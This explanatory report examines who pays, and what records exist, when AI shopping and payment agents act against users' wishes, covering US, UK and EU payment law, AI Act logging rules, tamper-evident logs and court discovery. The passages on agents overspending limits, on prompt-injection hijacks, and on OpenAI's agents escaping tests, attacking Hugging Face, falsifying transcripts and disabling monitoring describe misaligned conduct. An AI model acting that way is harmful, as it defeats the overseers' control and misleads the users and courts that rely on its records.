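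AP2's specification leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later. Its budget limit does require somebody to track the total spent under a Payment Mandate. AP2 also forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases at once, but it lets the card network and the payment companies decide whether to reject the duplicates.

### Whether the bank has to refund the user

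A user with an unwanted $30 charge will probably go to their bank first. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is "unauthorized" if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The consumer can normally recover most or all of the money lost to an unauthorized transfer.

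But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. According to the official commentary, the consumer is therefore fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

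Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. This doesn't much help a user who disputes a transfer made through an agent. If the agent is the user's tool, the user initiated the transfer. If the provider initiated it through the agent, the provider is an organisation to which the user furnished the card.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a memo by the law firm Goodwin, treats the question of liability as largely settled. It says users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they had told the bank they were revoking permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, is more cautious and says only that the consumer "may be liable". Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warned that banks might unwittingly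 take on the risk of agents' mistakes. The strength of the bank's position depends on what went wrong.

Suppose an agent misreads an instruction to find a shirt and buys one. The agent had no authority to buy it, but the user had furnished the card, so the exclusion for furnished cards probably applies and the user bears the loss. If the user keeps the shirt, they have also received a benefit. The user would have a stronger case if they had never given the agent the card and it had used a number saved in a browser.

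**The agent exceeds a limit.** The user sets a limit of $30 and the agent spends $40. This is very close to the commentary's example of a co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given, so the user probably loses again. The outcome might differ if the bank had agreed to enforce the limit, for example by issuing a card number capped at $30. The user could then argue that the bank made an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E treats as a separate kind of error.

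A prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page, can make an agent pay a criminal or reveal the user's card number. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the access device from the consumer by fraud, so the user has a strong claim if the agent reveals the card number and the criminal then uses it. If the agent makes the payment itself, the bank can argue that the agent initiated the transfer and that the user had trusted it with the card. The user can reply that the criminal initiated the transfer by tricking the agent. There is no settled rule on which argument prevails.

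The agent's transcript may be the only record that distinguishes these versions of the hijack, and the bank doesn't have it. This could hurt the bank as well as the user, because in a lawsuit over a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, the Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised.

The exclusion is harder to apply to sub-agents. The regulation refers to a person who got the access device, here the card, from the consumer. The user gave the card to the first agent, which may have passed it to a second company that the user had never heard of. A bank would say that the user took that risk.

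### Credit cards, and the deadlines

US credit card law isn't much more favourable to the user on authority. It treats a charge as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the user's conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to think the agent had permission, and giving the agent a working card may be enough.

A credit card user has another ground for complaint. Under Regulation Z, the credit card counterpart of Regulation E, a billing error includes a charge for goods that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A user who refuses the shirt when it arrives could try this argument, although the card company might reply that the agent was the user's designee and had accepted it. The argument is much less promising for Wagman's holiday, because the airline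 and the hotel supplied what the agent booked. A credit card user can also withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, whereas with a debit card the money has already left the account.

The deadlines differ too:

| | US debit cards and transfers | US credit cards | UK and EU payment services rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to report the problem** | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 60 days after the card company sends the statement, in writing | Without undue delay, and within 13 months of the payment |
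| **Time for the bank to act** | 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally refunds the money (90 for most debit card purchases) | Two billing cycles, and at most 90 days | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud |
| **Usual cap on the customer's loss if the payment was unauthorised** | $50 for a lost or stolen card if the customer reports it within two business days, with higher losses possible after that | $50 | £35 in the UK, €50 in the EU |

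In the UK and the EU, the main question is whether the payer consented to the payment in the form agreed with their bank. The rules have no general exclusion for payments made by someone the customer gave the card to, and a bank's record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. This makes the shirt case more open than it is under Regulation E. The bank would say that the user consented by setting up the agent, while the user would say that they never consented to this payment. But customers bear the whole loss if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, broke the rules for keeping their credentials safe. Typing a bank password into an agent's app could count as such a breach.

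Europe's rules also cover payment initiation services, which are licensed firms that start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. If a customer denies authorising one of these payments, the bank refunds the customer first. The payment service must then compensate the bank if it was responsible, and it has the burden of proving that its part of the process worked properly. The same rules would apply to an agent's provider that held such a licence.

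An older law, the Consumer Credit Act 1974, covers British credit cards. Cardholders generally aren't liable when someone who isn't acting as their agent uses the card. But the card company can hold them liable if that person got the card with their consent, a rule similar to the American exclusion.

### Who should pay

Citi, PNC and Citizens now say in their terms that customers are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to Inteligencia's blog post *AI Agent Liability* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that banks are also trying to keep agents out altogether and that lawyers expect litigation. California is looking into whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December.

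The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it, so the effect of the banks' terms depends on the case. When a user gave the agent a card and the agent overspent, the terms mostly repeat what the law probably provides anyway. If the terms also make customers pay when a criminal hijacks the agent, they may go beyond what the law allows. Customers who read such a term might still believe it and never file a claim.

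The banks are right that they can't see what a customer told an agent and didn't choose the agent. But most customers can't inspect the agent either, and only the provider can change how it behaves. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would suit the shirt case well, but it is harder to apply to the holiday, where the provider could say that the user never mentioned the beach.

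Goodwin expects the real legal risk to come from disputes like this between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf. Regulation E's exclusion protects the bank, but whether the provider owes the user compensation depends on the provider's contract and the general law.

Wagman suggests that whoever could have prevented a loss most cheaply should bear it. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards, making the side that hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. Under AP2, the same approach might make a shop pay if it accepted an order outside the user's limits, because checking those limits is the shop's job, and might make the provider pay if the agent bought something the user had forbidden. Someone would still need records to show which of these had happened.

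The industry hasn't agreed on an answer. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, told Payments Dive that the rules were "not fully formed yet". Wagman doubts that the companies writing the payment protocols will settle it, since each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

American Express has gone further than most. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a programme that extends the company's purchase protections to transactions by AI agents, and a system for checking that those transactions reflect what the user intended. A card company can afford to offer these protections while agents make so few purchases.

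## Records: what is written down and whether it can be trusted

Before anyone can decide who pays for an unwanted shirt that an AI agent bought, someone has to show what the agent did. Most of the evidence will be computer records that companies made for their own purposes, such as fixing faults and billing customers. These records vary in what they contain, how long companies keep them, and whether an outsider could tell if a company had changed them.

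### What one purchase leaves behind

Suppose the agent placed the order at 9:16, two minutes after it started looking. A thorough record of that one action would have eight parts:

| Part | What it would contain for the shirt | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | The user's request to find a shirt for less than $30 and not buy it, plus the provider's standing instructions to the model | The provider |
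| **Retrieved content** | The shop's product page as the agent read it | The provider, if it saved a copy |
| **Tool call** | "Place order", with the item, size, price and address | The provider and the shop |
| **Response** | The order number and total | The provider and the shop |
| **Permission check** | The access token was in date and allowed new orders | The shop |
| **Time** | 9:16:04 by the provider's clock, 9:16:07 by the shop's | Each company separately |
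| **Human approval** | None | The provider |
| **Reasoning** | What the model wrote before it placed the order | The provider, if it saved it |

The retrieved content matters because web pages change. If the product page contained a prompt injection on Tuesday and somebody removed it on Wednesday, the provider's saved copy may be the only evidence of it.

The absence of human approval matters here, but it is awkward to record. If the provider's software makes an entry only when a user approves something, an investigator can't tell whether nobody approved a purchase or the software failed to record the approval. It would be better for the software to record every purchase that went ahead without approval.

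Even if all eight parts exist, they aren't much use unless someone can connect them. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The logs contained all the agents' tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could match the calls to the applicants' cases. Fixing this meant attaching a case number to every tool call, which required changing every tool's interface.

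The agents had also been working from an out-of-date policy, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. An investigator needs to know which version of a document the agent read to spot that kind of mistake, and the system now records the version each time. All this happened within one deployment, where somebody could order the change. For the shirt, the provider, the shop and the payment companies would all have to agree on a common number.

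### Logs, transcripts, receipts and audit trails

The shop's log lists the shirt order among thousands of other customers' requests, while the provider's transcript covers only the one run. Each company can keep its record internal.

A receipt is a statement that one party gives another about a particular event, so at least two parties can have a copy. AP2's signed receipts are an example. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind, a cryptographic proof that a payment was completed. For example, it would show that a shop was paid for a shirt, but not that the user wanted the shirt.

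An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets an independent person follow one transaction from beginning to end and check it against a rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and says that it depends on data and decisions being available, accessible and traceable. A company can therefore have enormous logs and no audit trail, as in the credit deployment. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent software they used could, without additions, produce a record good enough to explain a refusal to an applicant, an explanation that US law requires lenders to give.

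Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles in their report on managing agents. The report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that an agent's decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". They say developers should record nearly everything in the table above, as well as the plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. They also say deployers should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident.

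When agents from several organisations work together, the report makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records coherent. That works for a bank that has hired three suppliers, but not for buying the shirt, because nobody runs both the user's agent and the shop. The principle also doesn't define who counts as an authorised party, so a bystander might be excluded.

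### Why money is easier to follow than data

When an AI agent pays for a shirt by card, the user's bank records the money leaving, the shop's bank records it arriving, and the card network keeps its own record. Each company has a reason to catch mistakes, because they would leave its books unbalanced. If one company loses or alters its record, an investigator can look for the payment in the others'.

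Copying a file, unlike transferring money, leaves the original in place and changes nobody's balance. The system that stored the file may not have recorded the copying either. Amazon's cloud storage, for instance, logs reads of individual files only if the customer turns on that logging. The recipient has no reason to issue a receipt, especially if the copy was stolen.

In 2023, hackers linked to China read US government email on Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed because it had paid for a more expensive plan that logged each time someone accessed a message. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have this log. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these records at no extra charge.

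Agents make this harder, since they can pass on a file's contents without copying the file. Suppose a user lets an agent read their medical records to book a physiotherapist, and the agent types "recovering from spinal surgery" into a clinic's enquiry form. The medical system logs one authorised read and the clinic logs a routine enquiry. Only the transcript shows that the agent took the phrase from the medical records. If the agent had paraphrased it, software that scans outgoing messages for copied text might have missed it.

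### What companies disclose about their agents' records

There is little public information about what deployed agents log. The best survey is probably the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They chose 30 prominent agents (12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business tools) and tried to fill in 45 fields for each, using public documents and what the developers told them.

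For 12 of the 30 agents, the study found either no way for users to monitor usage or only a notice when they reached a limit. For many of the business tools, it could not determine whether customers could see a record of an individual run. For 21 agents, it found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with an AI.

These figures measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. A provider could keep perfect transcripts without disclosing them. But a user choosing between two agents can't consider records they don't know about, and a lawyer deciding what to ask for after a loss has to guess what exists.

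### The EU's logging rules, and when they start

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to keep logs of AI systems, but the duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and deployer monitor how it works.

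Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the result. For any other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Bengio and colleagues think regulators around the world are converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and full enough to reconstruct a decision. Article 12 clearly requires automatic records but doesn't mention tamper evidence.

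Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Both apply only to logs under the company's control, so a shop that rents an agent and can't see the agent's logs doesn't have to keep them.

Six months is also less than half the 13 months that EU customers have to report an unauthorised payment. A customer who complains in the tenth month could find that the bank still has the payment record but the log of what the agent did is gone. The Act doesn't set a longer period for payment agents, though a regulator could argue that their purpose calls for one.

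Most shopping and payment agents probably aren't high-risk anyway. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Act classes a system as high-risk only if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, and shopping isn't on it. The nearest entry is assessing whether people are creditworthy.

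The guidelines count payment services as essential, but only to decide which credit assessments are covered. An agent that pays a phone bill is therefore outside the high-risk class, although a system that decides whether the customer can have an overdraft to pay it may be included. Systems mainly for detecting fraud are also outside the class, as are assistants that only help someone fill in a loan application. A company can't avoid the class by splitting a credit assessment among several linked agents, because the Commission would judge them as a single system.

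It is less certain whether general-purpose agents are high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An assistant that people mostly use for shopping could then be high-risk because it could also score loan applicants. Excluding such uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

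None of these logging duties applies yet, even to high-risk agents. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many web pages still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

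Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Providers often replace the models behind their agents, so many exemptions will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The Act also leaves out people who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes, because they don't count as deployers. Senator Warner's draft bill, which isn't law, would require many ordinary shopping agents to keep records for their users.

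### How brokers have to keep records

Financial regulators have required detailed records for much longer. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to keep specified records, mostly for three or six years. A firm that stores them electronically must use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system with an audit trail. The audit trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original. A senior executive or an outside company must also promise the SEC to hand over the records if the firm doesn't.

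When a broker's AI agent buys shares for a customer, the rule covers the record of that order just as if a person had placed it. Guda and colleagues cite 2026 guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, under which firms remain responsible for decisions influenced by generative AI. Banks have less guidance, because the guidance on managing models that US bank regulators revised in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

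The SEC's experience also shows that storage rules don't preserve records that never enter the archive. From 2021 it fined financial firms more than $2 billion in total because staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and similar apps that their employers weren't archiving. The firms could have stored everything in their official archives correctly and still missed these messages. An agent that sends a message through a channel its deployer doesn't log creates the same gap.

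### Changing $30 to $300

A company that keeps its own log can usually edit it. A tamper-evident record lets other people detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them. The most common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

Suppose a user set a limit of $30 and the agent bought a jacket for $280. The provider would look much better if the limit had been $300. Its log has three entries, each with a short code in place of a real hash. Each code is found by adding the previous code to the number in the entry, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits.

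| Entry | Original code | Code if the limit becomes $300 |
|---|---|---|
| User sets a limit of **$30** | (0 + 30) × 7 = 210, so **210** | (0 + 300) × 7 = 2,100, so **100** |
| Agent buys a jacket for $280 | (210 + 280) × 7 = 3,430, so **430** | (100 + 280) × 7 = 2,660, so **660** |
| Shop confirms order number 512 | (430 + 512) × 7 = 6,594, so **594** | (660 + 512) × 7 = 8,204, so **204** |

If an employee of the provider changes only the limit, anyone who recalculates the first code will get 100 where the log has 210. If the employee corrects that code too, the second one no longer fits, because the software calculated it from 210. (It is easy to cheat with this sum, since a limit of $1,030 also gives 210. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 cover all the text in an entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.)

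But the employee can also recalculate all three codes. The new codes, 100, 660 and 204, make a consistent chain, so a judge who sees only that chain can't tell that it isn't the original. A computer could rebuild a chain with thousands of entries in less than a second.

The provider can rule this out by giving an outsider the latest code. If it had sent 594 to the shop at 9:17, a chain that ended in 204 would show that the log had been changed. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, because a proper hash reveals almost nothing about what went into it. In 1995 Surety, a company that certifies when documents were created, began printing its codes in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so it could not have rewritten its records unnoticed without altering every copy of the newspaper.

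A provider that lodges a code every midnight can still edit that day's entries until then. It could also keep two chains and lodge a code from one with the user and a code from the other with a regulator. The user and the regulator would find out only if they compared their codes.

None of this shows that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a bug had recorded the limit as $300 at the start, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. People investigating the Hugging Face attack had to deal with falsified transcripts, and hashing a transcript that is already false doesn't correct it.

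A chain can't show that the log is complete either. Guda and colleagues number the events in each case so that a deleted event leaves a gap. They also prove mathematically that their checking procedure catches any case that breaks their rules, but the proof assumes that every action goes through the logging software. If an agent bypasses that software, its action never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

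### Signatures, trusted hardware and blockchains

Other methods make it harder to change a record later, but none of them solves the problems of false and missing entries:

| Method | Can the log's holder change an entry later without detection? | Can the holder leave something out? | Can an entry be false from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash chain kept by the holder** | Yes, by rebuilding the chain | Yes | Yes |
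| **Hash chain with a code lodged outside** | Only before lodging the code | Yes, before lodging the code | Yes |
| **Holder's own signature** | Yes, by signing a new version | Yes | Yes |
| **Another party's signature** | No, unless that party helps or loses its key | Yes, although the other party may have a copy | Yes, if the other party is mistaken or lying |
| **Trusted hardware** | Only by breaking into the chip, or by replacing the log with an older copy | Yes, if the action bypasses the chip | Yes, if the chip receives false information |
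| **Public blockchain** | No, in practice | Yes | Yes, except for payments on the blockchain itself |

A provider that signs a record can't later disown it, which is useful if the record hurts the provider's case. The provider's signature is weak evidence in its favour. The shop's signature on the jacket order is better evidence against the shop, and also protects the order from changes by the provider.

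Trusted hardware is a sealed-off part of a processor. It can run a program out of reach of the computer's owner and sign a statement identifying that program. A provider could use it to show that its published logging software made the log. But the provider, or a cloud company it pays, has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD trusted hardware. A dishonest owner could use those keys to fake the signed statement.

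A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so one company can't quietly rewrite it. For an x402 payment, the blockchain entry is the payment itself, so the amount recorded can't differ from the amount paid, as it could in a separate log. But if a provider writes "user approved $300" on a blockchain, the blockchain preserves that statement without checking whether it is true. It would also be unwise to put personal data there, because nobody could delete it. For an ordinary log, a blockchain is mostly useful as a durable place to store a hash.

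A small shop or a single user could achieve much of this without special technology by getting a copy of the record at the time. If the provider emailed the user "Your limit is $30" at 9:14, it would have trouble claiming later that the limit was $300.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a court trusts a computer record that the accused can't check. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting. The cases relied on data from Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu.

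The Post Office's Horizon system recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster, the person running the branch, responsible for the difference. But bugs could make Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could also change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years.

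Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, repeatedly phoned the Post Office about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he couldn't afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the High Court held him liable for about £26,000, and an order to pay £321,000 of the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, had lawyers who asked several times for more of Horizon's data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

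Fujitsu protected Horizon's archived records with checksums, which are hashes used to detect changes, and its employees described these protections in statements for prosecutions. But the checksums could not detect errors Horizon had made before the records were archived. The Post Office often didn't fetch the archived data, partly because its contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests it could make without paying more.

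The Horizon system was properly examined only after 555 people sued. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original version of the system had not been "remotely robust". The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

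Subpostmasters worked in the branch, so they knew roughly what they had sold, and some kept paper records to compare with Horizon's figures. A user whose agent shopped while they were asleep has no memory of what it did and may have no record except the provider's, which would be even harder to challenge than Horizon's figures were.

### How courts treat computer records

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, criticised it as impractical. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

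The presumption saves a lot of time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But a defendant who does doubt it, like Misra, has to find some evidence of a fault, and that evidence may be in the accuser's files.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption for criminal cases, which was still in force at the end of that year. The ministry was mainly interested in evidence that software generates, rather than evidence that a device only captures, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's transcript contains both kinds. The system captures the user's message "don't buy it", while an entry reading "purchase authorised" is the software's own conclusion. A new rule might therefore have to treat two lines of the same transcript differently.

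In the United States, a party that offers a computer record as evidence generally has to show that the record is genuine. Since 2017, the party has been able to do this with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of a witness in court. For a copy of a file, the certificate can rely on matching hashes, which are a sensible way to prove that the copy is accurate, although a copy of a false log would also pass.

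Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine output offered without expert testimony. If a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence, the judge could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires enough data and reliable methods reliably applied. The rule wouldn't cover simple scientific instruments.

Proposed Rule 707 would probably cover a program's finding, based on the agent's transcript, that the user had probably consented. It probably wouldn't cover the shop's list of orders and times, because a clerk could testify to that. The federal courts' rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Department of Justice opposed it, and some critics argue that the existing rules are enough. The rule also needs approval from the Supreme Court and a period of review by Congress,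 so it can't take effect before December 2027.

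## Access: who can obtain the records after harm

The user in the shirt dispute can probably scroll back in the agent's app to the message that told it not to buy, but the provider usually holds the rest of the transcript. How much of the rest outsiders can get depends on who they are, and the person who lost the money rarely has the strongest right to see it.

### What a regulator can demand

In October 2026 the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a probe it had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from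 Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). OpenAI promised in a statement to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

The FTC can send a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, to any person or company that it has reason to believe holds material relevant to an unfair or deceptive business practice. The agency has to describe the conduct it is investigating, but it doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. If the recipient refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

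A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The deception test probably explains the request for marketing materials. If a provider advertised that its agents always ask before buying, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the provider's records of purchases that nobody approved.

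This is little help to the customer left with an unwanted shirt, because the FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints. It also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so the customer can't normally get the provider's answers from it. The FTC has no authority over banks, which have their own regulators.

European data protection authorities can also order any company that handles personal data to give them the information they need for an investigation, and they can enter its premises. The AI Act will let authorities demand the logs of high-risk systems, but only once the postponed duties start.

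### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can answer a subpoena without revealing much. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. His office subpoenaed the company on 30 September for more detail about its security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November.

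The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and published detailed reports on the Hugging Face hack. A spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

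During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The suit relies on two parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how tightly it controlled its tests. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each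 of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The evidence may matter more than the penalties. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be much worse than missing them, and staff messages and monitoring alerts could show which happened. The state could also ask for the transcripts of the 80 or so incidents, which might identify victims who don't yet know that an agent got into their systems.

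But the allegations are untested, and if the parties settle, most of the evidence will probably stay private. Some of it may never have been recorded. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, Boone reports. METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Some of the evidence about what an agent did may therefore be another model's description of it.

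### What a litigant can demand

Private plaintiffs in the United States can use discovery too. If an agent sent $40,000 to the wrong account and the customer sued the provider, the customer could ask for the transcript, the agent's standing instructions and reports of similar mistakes. Under the federal rules, which many states' rules resemble, the provider normally has 30 days to respond. It must produce material that is relevant and proportionate to what is at stake, except privileged material such as its lawyers' advice. The customer could also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as the bank that received the money.

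Discovery usually starts only after the customer has filed a complaint, and in federal court the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. A customer who doesn't know what the agent did may not reach discovery, even though the transcript would supply the missing facts.

The provider may also have deleted the transcript by then. A company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and until then it can delete logs on its usual schedule. A harmed customer therefore has reason to write to the provider straight away and ask it to keep the records of that run. A federal judge can tell the jury to assume that records deleted after that would have hurt the provider's case, but only if the judge or jury finds that the provider meant to keep them from the customer; careless deletion carries milder penalties.

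A customer disputing a $30 shirt purchase would be in small claims court, which allows little or no discovery. Many consumer contracts also require private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower than in court. Blycha and colleagues predict that existing legal processes will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" for tracing an agent's acts to the person who should be liable. That prediction seems too pessimistic for a $40,000 transfer by a well-known provider's agent, but about right for the shirt or for a payment that passed through five companies' agents.

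### The EU Product Liability Directive

Most courts in continental Europe have nothing like American discovery, so claimants largely have to find their own evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, changes this for people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Products released earlier stay under rules from 1985.

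ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company counts as an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or sells it under its own brand. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't at fault, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid this liability. The victim doesn't have to be a customer.

If a user asked an agent to tidy a folder of family photos and the agent deleted them, a claim would go roughly like this:

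1. The user sues the provider and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. It might be enough to show that the photos vanished minutes after the agent opened the folder.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the transcript. The order can't go beyond what is necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
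3. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The provider can still try to prove otherwise.
4. The user still has to prove the damage and show that the defect caused it. The court can presume the cause if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. It can also presume a defect or its cause if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user has shown that the point is likely.

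Chambers' *Defective by design* considers this right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation. The presumption in the third step makes the order effective, because a provider can't win simply by withholding evidence. But the order covers only evidence the provider has. A provider that deleted its logs before anyone complained could say it had nothing to disclose, and the user would have to rely on the other presumptions.

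The directive also covers only certain kinds of loss:

| What the agent did | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| **Bought an unwanted $30 shirt** | No, because lost money alone doesn't count |
| **Sent $40,000 to the wrong account** | No, for the same reason |
| **Deleted family photos** | Yes, although there may be nothing to compensate if the user has a free backup |
| **Deleted a company's customer list** | No, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
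| **Sent a medical file to a stranger** | No, not for the loss of privacy alone |
| **Reordered the wrong medicine, which made the user ill** | Yes |

The directive therefore excludes the loss from an unwanted purchase, and the disclosure order isn't available for it. Someone in the EU with an unwanted charge has to rely on the payment rules, contract law or another national claim. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, a kind of harm the directive doesn't cover.

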